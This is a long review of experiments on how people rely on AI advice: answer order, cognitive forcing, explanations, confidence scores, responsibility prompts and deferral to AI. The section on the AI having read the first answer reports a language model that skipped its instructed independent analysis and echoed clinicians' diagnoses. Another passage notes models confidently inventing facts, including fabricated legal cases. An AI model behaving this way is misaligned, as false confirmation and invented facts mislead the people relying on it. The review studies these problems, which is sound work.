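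The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract but 87% according to its results section. The abstract probably uses the median, which the discussion reports as 89.5%, while the results section uses the mean. The mean is the fairer comparison with the clinicians' average scores, but it is based on only 30 of the AI's responses, five for each case.

AI-first had a clearer lead, of 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), on the final diagnosis and recommended next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. This is the trial's best evidence that order matters, but the trial's design and analysis weaken it. The comparison was one of several secondary ones, and it relied on a simple test that doesn't account for each clinician contributing several cases. The researchers also randomized sessions of up to five people instead of individuals. The two arms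 ended up with different mixes of hospitals, with one hospital supplying 56% of the AI-first clinicians and 35% of the others.

Clinicians took an average of 631 seconds per case in the AI-first arm and 688 in the AI-second arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Six clinicians in the AI-second arm had not followed the instructions on every case. When Everett and colleagues left them out, the AI-second average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. The researchers decided on that analysis after the trial, so it is suggestive at best.

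The first answers in the AI-second arm show how often the AI helped and how often it did harm. After clinicians saw its response, their scores on actionable decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The AI-first arm has no such figures, so the AI may have worsened just as many good decisions there without anyone noticing. The 75% figure for usual resources also comes entirely from the AI-second clinicians' first answers, and nobody knows how the AI-first clinicians would have scored on their own.

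### Physicians who did better by answering first

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. They asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses with the physician answering first, the AI answering first, or no AI. Physicians made the best diagnoses when they answered first and the worst when they had no AI.

The recordings of the physicians' reasoning suggest why. Those who answered first worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong (called "discrimination" in signal detection theory), and gained more from good advice that contradicted them. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, mainly became less willing to accept the AI's flags when they answered first.

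Thinking aloud may partly explain the difference, because a physician who has to talk while reading the AI's advice can't easily click past it the way many of the veterinary radiologists seem to have. If so, human-first may work well only when something makes people reconsider their answer, and the result may not carry over to a busy clinic where physicians don't have to think aloud.

### Comparisons outside medicine

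In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people recruited online imagined working in a university's student support office. They looked at the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 real students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the right prediction for 11 of the 15. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest answered before seeing it.

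Participants overrelied on the AI more when they answered first. The odds that their final answer matched a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as when the AI answered first. The whole study also took them longer, 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. They were right 67% of the time before they saw the AI's prediction, and they switched in 35% of the cases where it contradicted them. Across both orders, final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's.

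This result is the opposite of what both arguments about anchoring predict. Spillner and colleagues think that putting effort into a case first made people more open to the AI's suggestion. But their measure counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, so there is another possible explanation. People who make the same mistake as the AI before seeing its prediction have no reason to look again once it agrees with them, whereas people who see the wrong prediction at the start may find a reason to doubt it. The result also depends on only four students, those for whom the AI's prediction was wrong.

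*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, an undated working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions together. Teams that got early advice from an algorithm adopted it more readily and predicted better, but they put less effort into working out together how the predictors related to the outcome. When the second experiment used a poor algorithm, early advice made the teams' predictions worse.

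Order can matter even when people are weighing two outside sources. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products and varied whether they read an AI summary of the customer reviews before or after reading reviews themselves. Whichever source came first anchored their opinion. Reviews could shift an opinion based on the summary, but the summary had much less effect on people who had already read reviews. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had influenced them. Opinions about products have no right answer, so the experiment measures influence and not accuracy. It suggests that people under an AI-first protocol may misjudge how much the AI has influenced them.

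### Why the results differ

The AI's accuracy relative to the person explains some of the pattern. In Everett's trial the AI scored 87% and unaided clinicians 75%, so almost anything that moved clinicians toward the AI's answers would have raised their scores. The results from the dog X-rays and the INSEAD experiments fit this too, since early advice helped when it was good and hurt when it was bad.

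Greater compliance can't explain the MRI result, though. The AI and the radiologists were each right about 80% of the time on their own, so copying the AI more often would have left the radiologists at about 80%. They reached about 84% under AI-first, so they must have chosen well between their own reading and the AI's, or read the scans better with its help. But without heat maps, they did just as well under human-first.

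Expertise affects how firmly people hold on to a first answer. Online participants gave up 35% of the predictions that the AI contradicted, while veterinary radiologists gave up about 5% of their findings. In the ECG experiment, advice without explanations raised novices' accuracy by 18 points under the human-first protocol, but experts' accuracy by only two. If experts rarely revise their answers, they benefit little from the AI under a human-first protocol.

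However, expertise alone does not explain whether people change their answers, because the physicians in Everett's trial often did. Their scores on actionable decisions rose or fell in more than 40% of cases. They received a written critique that compared their diagnoses with the AI's, and they could question it, whereas the veterinary radiologists received a score and a red triangle. A critique gives an expert something to reconsider, so what the AI shows after the person's first answer may matter as much as who answers first.

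Among the medical experiments described in detail above, only the MRI study had the same people use both orders. The others compared separate groups, some as small as eight people, so a difference in results could come from the people rather than the order. Random assignment evens out the groups on average, but not reliably with so few participants. A better experiment would first measure everyone's unaided accuracy, then have each person use both orders on different cases, rotating the cases so that neither order gets the easier ones.

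### When the AI has read the first answer

The experiments with images and student records tested whether people anchor on the AI. Everett and colleagues noticed that a language model can also anchor on the person. In the AI-second arm, the system received the case and the clinician's answers together, with instructions to finish an independent analysis before considering those answers. The researchers read the transcripts and suspected that it wasn't doing so.

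To check, they randomly drew 29 encounters from each arm, all from the same two cases. In 48% of the AI-second encounters, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. They then compared the same kind of first answers with the AI's analyses from the AI-first arm, where it had not seen any clinician's answer, and all three diagnoses appeared in 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample is small and the researchers planned the check only after the trial, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 48% and 3%.

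A second opinion is valuable because it can be wrong on different cases from the first. Suppose a doctor is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and a language model working alone is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. The model would contradict the doctor on 170 of her 200 mistakes, and when the two agreed, they would be right 96% of the time. Now suppose the model sees her answer first and repeats it in half of the cases. It would contradict only 85 of her mistakes, and they would be right 87% of the time when they agreed. The model's confirmation looks equally confident in both situations, so the doctor can't tell which one she is in.

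When an AI repeats a clinician's first answer, the false confirmation may make her less likely to reconsider it. Kourtidis and colleagues suggested that physicians may become more confident and more biased when they find their own diagnostic hypothesis among a system's suggestions. In Everett's trial, the AI tended to repeat clinicians' answers, so those who answered before seeing its response got a weaker check on their first answers. This may have contributed to their lower score on actionable decisions.

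Some models anchor more strongly than others. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult published cases. Each model analyzed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of diagnoses. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model. For GPT-5 it was about 10 points with reasoning switched off and 2 to 4 at higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's results barely changed. The 48% in Everett's trial, which used a version of GPT-4, is therefore probably too high for newer models.

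Hiding the clinician's reasoning also has a drawback. When the models were given an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis 20 points more often on average. Some of that gain is copying, which gives the clinician no new information, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. They found that in three newer models, explicitly stating that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading lists while keeping the benefit of good ones.

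A more reliable safeguard is to have the model analyze the case before it receives the clinician's answer, then ask it to compare the two. The clinician can still answer first if she withholds her answer until the model has finished its analysis. In Everett's AI-second arm, clinicians pasted in the case and their own answers together. Outside a trial, even with these steps separated, the clinician would still have some influence on the model's analysis, because she would choose which symptoms to mention when typing up the case.

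## What reduces overreliance on AI advice?

In some experiments, people follow wrong advice less often when they have to think about the case before seeing the AI's answer, or when they can easily check that answer. Explanations alone often don't help and can make overreliance worse. But reducing overreliance helps only if people keep taking right advice. The doctor from the earlier examples, who changed 30 right answers to wrong ones by following the AI, could have avoided those errors by ignoring it, but she would also have lost its 65 corrections. For each design, we therefore need to know whether it improves people's discrimination (d′) or only makes them more reluctant to accept advice (a higher c).

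### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgments. It rests on the theory that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one, which they use sparingly because it takes effort. Someone who sees an AI's answer on every case may adopt a general rule such as "it's usually right" and stop weighing each answer. Cognitive forcing is meant to break that habit at the moment of decision.

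*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the idea with 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavor. A simulated AI got the ingredient right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

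In one of the experiment's six conditions, people worked without AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with a list of the ingredients it had recognized and an estimate of how each replacement would change the carbohydrate and flavor. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were forcing designs, in which people had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. Each person saw 12 scored meals per condition, and the AI was wrong on three.

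| Share who found the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who picked the ingredient it suggested fell from 64% to 48%, and the share who found the right one rose from 8% to 27%. They would still have done better on those meals without the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment which works best.

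Overall accuracy hardly changed, because forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong but lowered it by about five points on the three-quarters where the AI was right. If these effects were the same with a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time.

Forcing reduced people's reliance on wrong advice much more than their reliance on right advice. Using the group without AI as a baseline, we can estimate that people who saw the suggestion immediately took about 84% of the wrong advice that could have misled them and 53% of the right advice that could have corrected them. With forcing, people took about 45% of each. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, but only improved from worse than chance to chance. The estimate is rough because right and wrong advice were given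 for different meals. The AI's mistakes were also unusually easy to catch, since people only had to compare its list of ingredients with the photo, whereas a doctor can't catch a missed hairline fracture with such a simple check.

Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than the simpler ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues base their claim of a trade-off mainly on correlations. People who did better when the AI's advice was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it. The researchers interpret this as a drawback of making people think, but the lower trust may partly result from catching the AI's mistakes, which is a good reason to trust it less.

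The evidence that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking (those with a high need for cognition) is fairly thin. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised this group's share of fully correct decisions, meaning the right ingredient and the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Among the other half of participants, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two halves improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

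### Later tests of forcing

Forcing designs have not always reduced overreliance. As the previous section described, Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance when people had to answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that thinking harder helps only if the case contains information that reveals the right answer. People could find the starchy ingredient by looking at the photo, but they cannot tell from a patient's file what the patient will do next month.

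In 2025, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested a milder design, in which the AI gives only part of its solution and the person works out the rest. According to *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers with these partial explanations than with no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. This result fits poorly with the theory behind forcing, which predicts that people will think more when the AI gives them less of the solution. A complete solution may be easier to check because a person can follow it from start to finish.

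In the same experiment, participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to reason through the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions, according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026). If so, forcing is least effective on the problems people find hardest. People may also need the AI most on those problems, so relying on it there isn't always a mistake.

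De Jong also doubts the effect lasts. People who see the same prompt every day may learn to click through it, as they do with security warnings. A hospital that measures doctors by the number of cases they read has little reason to keep a 30-second delay, especially if a competing product doesn't have one.

The forcing designs above are harder to apply to chatbots. They depend on a single moment when the answer arrives, but in a long conversation the advice comes in pieces, and each piece may shift the person's view a little. According to *AI Watchdog*, no known study had tested cognitive forcing as a defense against manipulation in such conversations.

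### Why explanations disappoint

Explanations seem likely to reduce overreliance, because a person who sees that the AI's reasons are bad can reject its answer. For example, a doctor can ignore a reported fracture if the explanation shows that the AI based it on a smudge at the edge of the X-ray.

Early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in all the recent studies they compared, the AI alone was more accurate than people working either alone or with the AI. In one study, people predicted incomes with 65% accuracy, the AI with 75%, and the two together with 73%. When the AI is more accurate than they are, people can improve their accuracy just by agreeing with it more often, whether or not they understand its reasons.

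They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online participants, about 100 in each condition, judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

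Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation added. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were obvious, so people may have learned to discount its advice.

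They also tried to fix the problem by having the AI highlight the best evidence for the other answer as well as for its own when its confidence was low. People then agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. Explanations written by a person instead of the AI did no better on the reviews, although participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

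Cabitza's team uses the term "white-box paradox" for the same disappointing result in medicine, where letting people see how a system works leaves their accuracy unchanged or lower. In the experiments on knee scans and heart tracings described in the previous section, explanations had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy in either case, so the evidence that they do harm is weak. The evidence about reliance is better. Among doctors who answered first, explanations made them less likely to stick to a right answer against wrong advice in both experiments. On the heart tracings, explanations also made them more likely to accept right advice. This again looks like a greater readiness to accept advice rather than better judgment of it. The doctors became more accepting on the heart tracings even though the researchers had deliberately made 40% of those explanations wrong or partly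 irrelevant, which ought to have given the doctors a reason to object.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, and won't bother if checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task from scratch. In five studies with 731 participants, the researchers varied how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money people could earn, and all three affected overreliance. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people overrelied less when the explanation was simpler than the task and when a right answer paid more.

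On this view, many explanations failed because they did not save people any work in checking the AI's answer. Highlighting the positive words in a beer review, for example, doesn't settle whether the review is positive, so the reader still has to read the rest. An explanation that makes checking easier should help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because checking an answer gives them some evidence of whether it is right.

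In the wrist X-ray example, however, drawing a box around a suspected fracture can make false alarms quicker to catch without making missed fractures any quicker to catch. If the AI draws a box, the doctor can check that spot in a few seconds. If the AI reports no fracture, there is nothing to box, and the doctor has to read the whole image to check the answer.

Language models make explanations easy to produce but not easy to check. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn that these models present invented facts in the same fluent, confident language as true ones, and that people can mistake polish for reliability. One of their examples shows that easy checking isn't always enough. Lawyers filed a court brief that cited six cases invented by a language model. They could have looked up each case, but they didn't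 know they needed to. The ease of checking matters only once someone suspects an error, which is an argument for combining easy checks with some kind of forcing.

### Evidence in place of an answer

All of these designs start from the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that this is the mistake. Even cognitive forcing is built around a recommendation, because it makes people read explanations of the AI's decision. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which recommends nothing and gives evidence for and against each possibility the person is considering.

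In the wrist case, the doctor might suspect a hairline fracture and ask about it. The system would point to a faint line that supports her suspicion and to the smooth edge of the bone that counts against it. She could then ask about a sprain or an old, healed injury and get the evidence for and against each. The system would not give a diagnosis of its own, so she would have to decide for herself.

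This removes the simplest form of overreliance but not every form. The system still chooses which evidence to show, so a doctor can be misled by a one-sided selection. She may also ask only about the diagnosis she already favors. The usual measures of reliance don't work here because they count how often people follow the system's right and wrong answers, and this system gives none. An experimenter would have to compare people's accuracy when the evidence points to the right answer and when it points to a wrong one.

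In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied a similar setup, except that their AI gave a verdict. They asked 208 people recruited online to act as fact-checkers for eight claims each, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score, and participants could open two documents on which the verdict was based. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was right on half of the claims.

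The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. One saw only the verdict and the score, another also read the reasons for the verdict, and the last read why the AI's confidence was higher or lower, for example because its sources conflicted.

| What people saw besides the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% |
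| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. They also look like small changes in willingness to accept advice, because right and wrong verdicts rise and fall together. A d′ calculated from each row comes to about 1.0 in all three. (It is not comparable with the d′ of 0.43 in the earlier example, which counted only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI.)

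About 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of participants clicked on them. Putting the documents on the same screen probably helped, though participants also knew that the purpose of the task was to evaluate the claims. Explanations partly replaced the evidence, as 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

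Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's verdicts, whichever explanation they saw. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because every group had the evidence. To measure how much the documents helped people tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones, the experiment would have needed a group without them.

The pilot sessions give a better hint about evidence without a verdict. Participants had to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, and they often read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to bring attention back to the AI. That made sense for their study, but the original behavior is what Miller wants. This observation comes from only three people.

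People can also trust evidence for bad reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so participants guessed at their quality, and some trusted documents more because they contained statistics. The names of sources can have a similar effect. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people overrelied less on a language model's answers when the answers listed sources, even though they opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen accurate, high-quality sources. A model that attached respectable links to a wrong answer might well increase overreliance.

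### Showing how certain the AI is

A confidence score can help people distinguish good advice from bad even if they learn nothing new about the case. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 X-rays and a doctor on 760. The AI is right on 95% of the 500 images where it reports high confidence and 65% of the 500 where it reports low confidence. If the doctor is equally accurate on both halves, she can follow the AI when it is confident and her own judgment when it isn't, and get 475 + 380 = 855 right. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, the same rule would give her only 400 + 380 = 780, fewer than the 800 she would get by copying the AI every time.

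The value of a confidence score depends on its calibration, meaning how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of right answers. Bansal and colleagues found that their AI's raw scores were badly calibrated and corrected them before the main experiment. People who saw the AI's answers with the corrected scores did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. The scores may have contributed to this improvement, but no group saw the answers without them. In the experiment on meals, adding a confidence score to the explanation made no significant difference.

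People also respond to certainty scores that carry no information. In the fact-checking experiment, right verdicts were no more likely than wrong ones to have high certainty scores, yet participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Some scores were also hard to interpret. The AI judged the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty", although a random guess on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right.

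Warren and colleagues cite research in which hedges from a language model, such as "I'm not sure, but", reduced overreliance. A hedge helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model uses it more often when it is wrong. If the model hedges every answer, people will accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models often defaulted to confident answers and could not reliably express uncertainty, and that researchers still had trouble calculating it from outside the model. Until a particular model can express uncertainty reliably, its hedges are a poor basis for deciding which answers to check.

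### Changing who is responsible

People may also check advice more carefully if they will be held responsible for the result. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 96 physicians, 24 in each of four arms. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing exam. For each case, they gave a first diagnosis, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

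The arms differed in what the physicians read about responsibility, at the start and again before their final answers. Physicians in one arm read that they had full responsibility, and those in another read that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. In a "dynamic" arm, the reminders about responsibility were tied to the moments when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control arm had no such intervention.

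| | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 60% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 72% | 0.04 |

Many hospitals already assume that physicians are fully responsible, but telling physicians this had no detectable effect, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy (P = .07) and clearly widened the gap between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The dynamic arm outperformed the control by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

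There is indirect evidence that the dynamic arm improved discrimination between right and wrong advice. First answers were about equally accurate in all the arms, and physicians in the equal and dynamic arms changed their answers about equally often. Yet final accuracy was 22 points higher in the dynamic arm, so physicians there must have made better changes. However, Liu and Wu don't report results separately for right and wrong advice, or how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was right on nearly every case, as one might expect of a recent model on exam questions, it is hard to see how physicians in the equal arm could have revised more often than the control group and still been less accurate.

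The confidence results don't settle the matter either. A gap of 0.04 is too small to be an average over single cases, unless physicians were almost fully confident in right answers and had almost no confidence in wrong ones. It is more likely the difference between each physician's average confidence and average accuracy. A physician who is 70% confident in every diagnosis and right on 70% of them would have a gap of zero without any idea which ones are wrong.

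It is also unclear whether the mention of responsibility caused the effect. A reminder that appears when the physician and the AI disagree is a form of cognitive forcing, and a message such as "look at the case again" might have worked as well. A fifth arm with a neutral prompt at the same moment would test this. Nobody in the trial faced a real patient or a lawsuit, so it tested statements about responsibility rather than actual responsibility. Liu and Wu add that physicians who saw the reminders every day might stop noticing them.

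## When should the AI hold back its advice?

Holding back advice makes sense on cases where it would cause more errors than it would correct. With advice on request, the person sees the AI's answer only after asking for it. With selective advice, the system shows its answer only when it is likely to help. With delegation, either the AI or a person handles each case, without any advice. Calculations from an experiment with 227 radiologists favor delegation, mainly because the radiologists made poor use of the AI's advice.

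### Advice on request

With a help button, a doctor reads a wrist X-ray and sees the AI's answer only if she clicks for it. Wrong advice therefore can't mislead her on the images where she doesn't ask, but whether the button helps depends on who asks and when.

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose between two exercise plans for a fictional person and could sometimes click to see an AI's suggestion. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, clicked 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people with a low need for cognition. We would expect the opposite if people mainly asked for advice to save effort.

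People also tend to ask when they notice that they are stuck. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved puzzles by sliding cars around a small grid until a red one could get out. A third of them could press a button to ask the AI to make some moves for them. Another third set a timer before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in whenever they had done nothing for that long. The rest had no help. Everyone started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the AI made. Whatever they had left counted toward a bonus.

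The timer group, the button group and the group without AI got about equally far, although with only 22 people in each, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. People with help wasted fewer moves, but the timer group ended up with less money than the group without AI. The timer group rated the AI's help 5.0 out of 7 and the button group 4.1, a difference that was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how often people used help or how far they got. In the button group, the typical pause before a request for help was longer than about 92% of the same person's pauses in that puzzle.

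A stuck player can see that the red car is still on the grid, but a doctor who has overlooked a hairline fracture has no such cue. Suppose she feels sure about 600 of 1,000 X-rays and is wrong on 90 of those 600. She won't ask for advice on those 90, although an AI that is right 80% of the time would contradict her on about 72 of them if its errors were independent of hers. A timer wouldn't help either, because she doesn't hesitate. The puzzle experiment also couldn't test whether people handle bad advice better when they ask for it, because its AI always played the shortest solution.

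### A threshold for showing advice

A system that decides for itself when to show advice needs an estimate of what the advice will do. For a group of similar yes-or-no cases, the accuracy formula introduced earlier gives the expected gain from showing it:

gain = (1 − pH)·pAI·HR − pH·(1 − pAI)·FAR

The first term is the share of cases in which advice corrects a mistake, and the second is the share in which it spoils a right answer. The system should show its advice only if the difference is positive. Designers can weight the two terms if, for example, a missed fracture does more harm than a needless cast. Take the doctor from the earlier examples, who is right on 76% of X-rays and accepts 34% of the right advice that contradicts her and 20% of the wrong advice. For her, the difference is positive when the AI is right on more than about 65% of such images. The AI can be less accurate than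 she is and still help, because she accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice.

Now suppose the AI is confident on 700 of 1,000 X-rays, where it is right 92% of the time, and uncertain on the other 300, where it is right 52% of the time. Overall it is still right on 80%.

| | Right on the 700 confident images | Right on the 300 uncertain images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 532 | 228 | 760 |
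| Doctor sees all advice | 576 | 219 | 795 |
| Doctor sees only confident advice | 576 | 228 | 804 |
| AI alone | 644 | 156 | 800 |

On the uncertain images, advice would correct about 13 of the doctor's mistakes but turn about 22 right answers into wrong ones. Hiding the advice on those images would therefore result in about nine more right answers, without any change in the doctor's judgment.

The AI's confidence isn't enough to set the threshold, however, because the threshold should also depend on how accurate the person is on each kind of case. The table assumes that the doctor does equally well on both groups of images. If the images that are hard for the AI are also hard for her, she might read 580 of the 700 correctly but only 180 of the 300 uncertain ones. Advice on those 300 would then correct about 21 mistakes and turn about 17 right answers into wrong ones, so the system should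 show it after all.

### Choosing the type of help

Some researchers have built systems that estimate whether advice will help. Buçinca and colleagues report that two separate studies, one by Noti and Chen and one by Ma and colleagues, found that people who received advice only when the system expected it to help were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

Buçinca and colleagues gave their system more options. For each choice between exercise plans, it could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help at random. They then sorted the decisions into 64 situations, defined by the person's need for cognition, what the person seemed to know, the kind of question, and whether the AI was right. A reinforcement learning algorithm used the results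 to pick the best kind of help for each situation. They trained one policy for accuracy on the current question and another for learning, which they measured by later questions without AI.

In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy beat a system that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. People with a high need for cognition scored 75% with it in the first experiment, compared with 71% for the AI alone. People with a low need for cognition scored 77% in the second, compared with 73% for the AI. The results for learning were weaker. The learning policy led to more learning than the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only for people with a low need for cognition. Neither experiment clearly showed that it led to more learning than always showing the recommendation.

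The accuracy results are inflated because the policy had access to whether the AI was right, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. When the AI was wrong, the policy mostly withheld help, or gave people with a low need for cognition a button that they seldom clicked. But each question had only two possible answers, so a system that could identify its own wrong answers could switch to the right ones without the person's help. The experiments show that withholding advice at the right times can raise accuracy, but a real system would gain less because it has to rely on an uncertain estimate of its own accuracy.

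The policy also had little data to learn from. Together, the 142 people made an average of only about 13 decisions for each combination of the 64 situations and four kinds of help. A hospital that wanted a separate policy for each doctor would face the same problem on a larger scale.

### Learning to defer

Selective advice still depends on the doctor using it well. In the example above, she rejects two-thirds of the AI's corrections, even on the 700 images where it is right 92% of the time. Suppose the hospital lets the AI decide those images and gives her the other 300 without advice. The AI gets 644 right and she gets 228, for a total of 872, which is 68 more than with selective advice. She also reads fewer than a third of the images.

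The simplest way to assign cases is to set a cutoff on the AI's confidence. Another approach, learning to defer, trains a model either to decide a case or to pass it to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a method for this in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. The training data contain the right answer for each case and the answer a person gave. Training penalizes the model's mistakes on cases it decides and the person's mistakes on cases it passes on, so the model learns to pass on cases that the person is more likely than the model to get right.

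When deciding whether to hold back, the AI should consider how accurate doctors are on similar cases as well as its own confidence. Suppose it is 70% sure of its answer on each of two X-rays. One shows a child's growth plate that merely resembles a break, and doctors are right on 90% of images like it. The other is badly blurred, and doctors are right on only 55% of images like it. The AI should leave the first image to the doctor and decide the second itself, although a cutoff based only on its own confidence would treat them alike. The AI may also get better at the cases it keeps, since it doesn't have to learn the ones that people handle well.

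How well such a model works depends on its record of the person's accuracy. If a hospital trains it on senior radiologists' answers, it may send the wrong cases to a trainee.

### Chest X-rays and 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether an AI should advise radiologists or divide the cases with them. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals, and showed them chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored their answers against the average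 opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

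The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Too few images had confident predictions that a finding was present to measure the effect of those predictions. Advice also helped radiologists who would have been unsure without it, but harmed those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. This gives some support to providing advice on request, although these radiologists did not choose when to see it.

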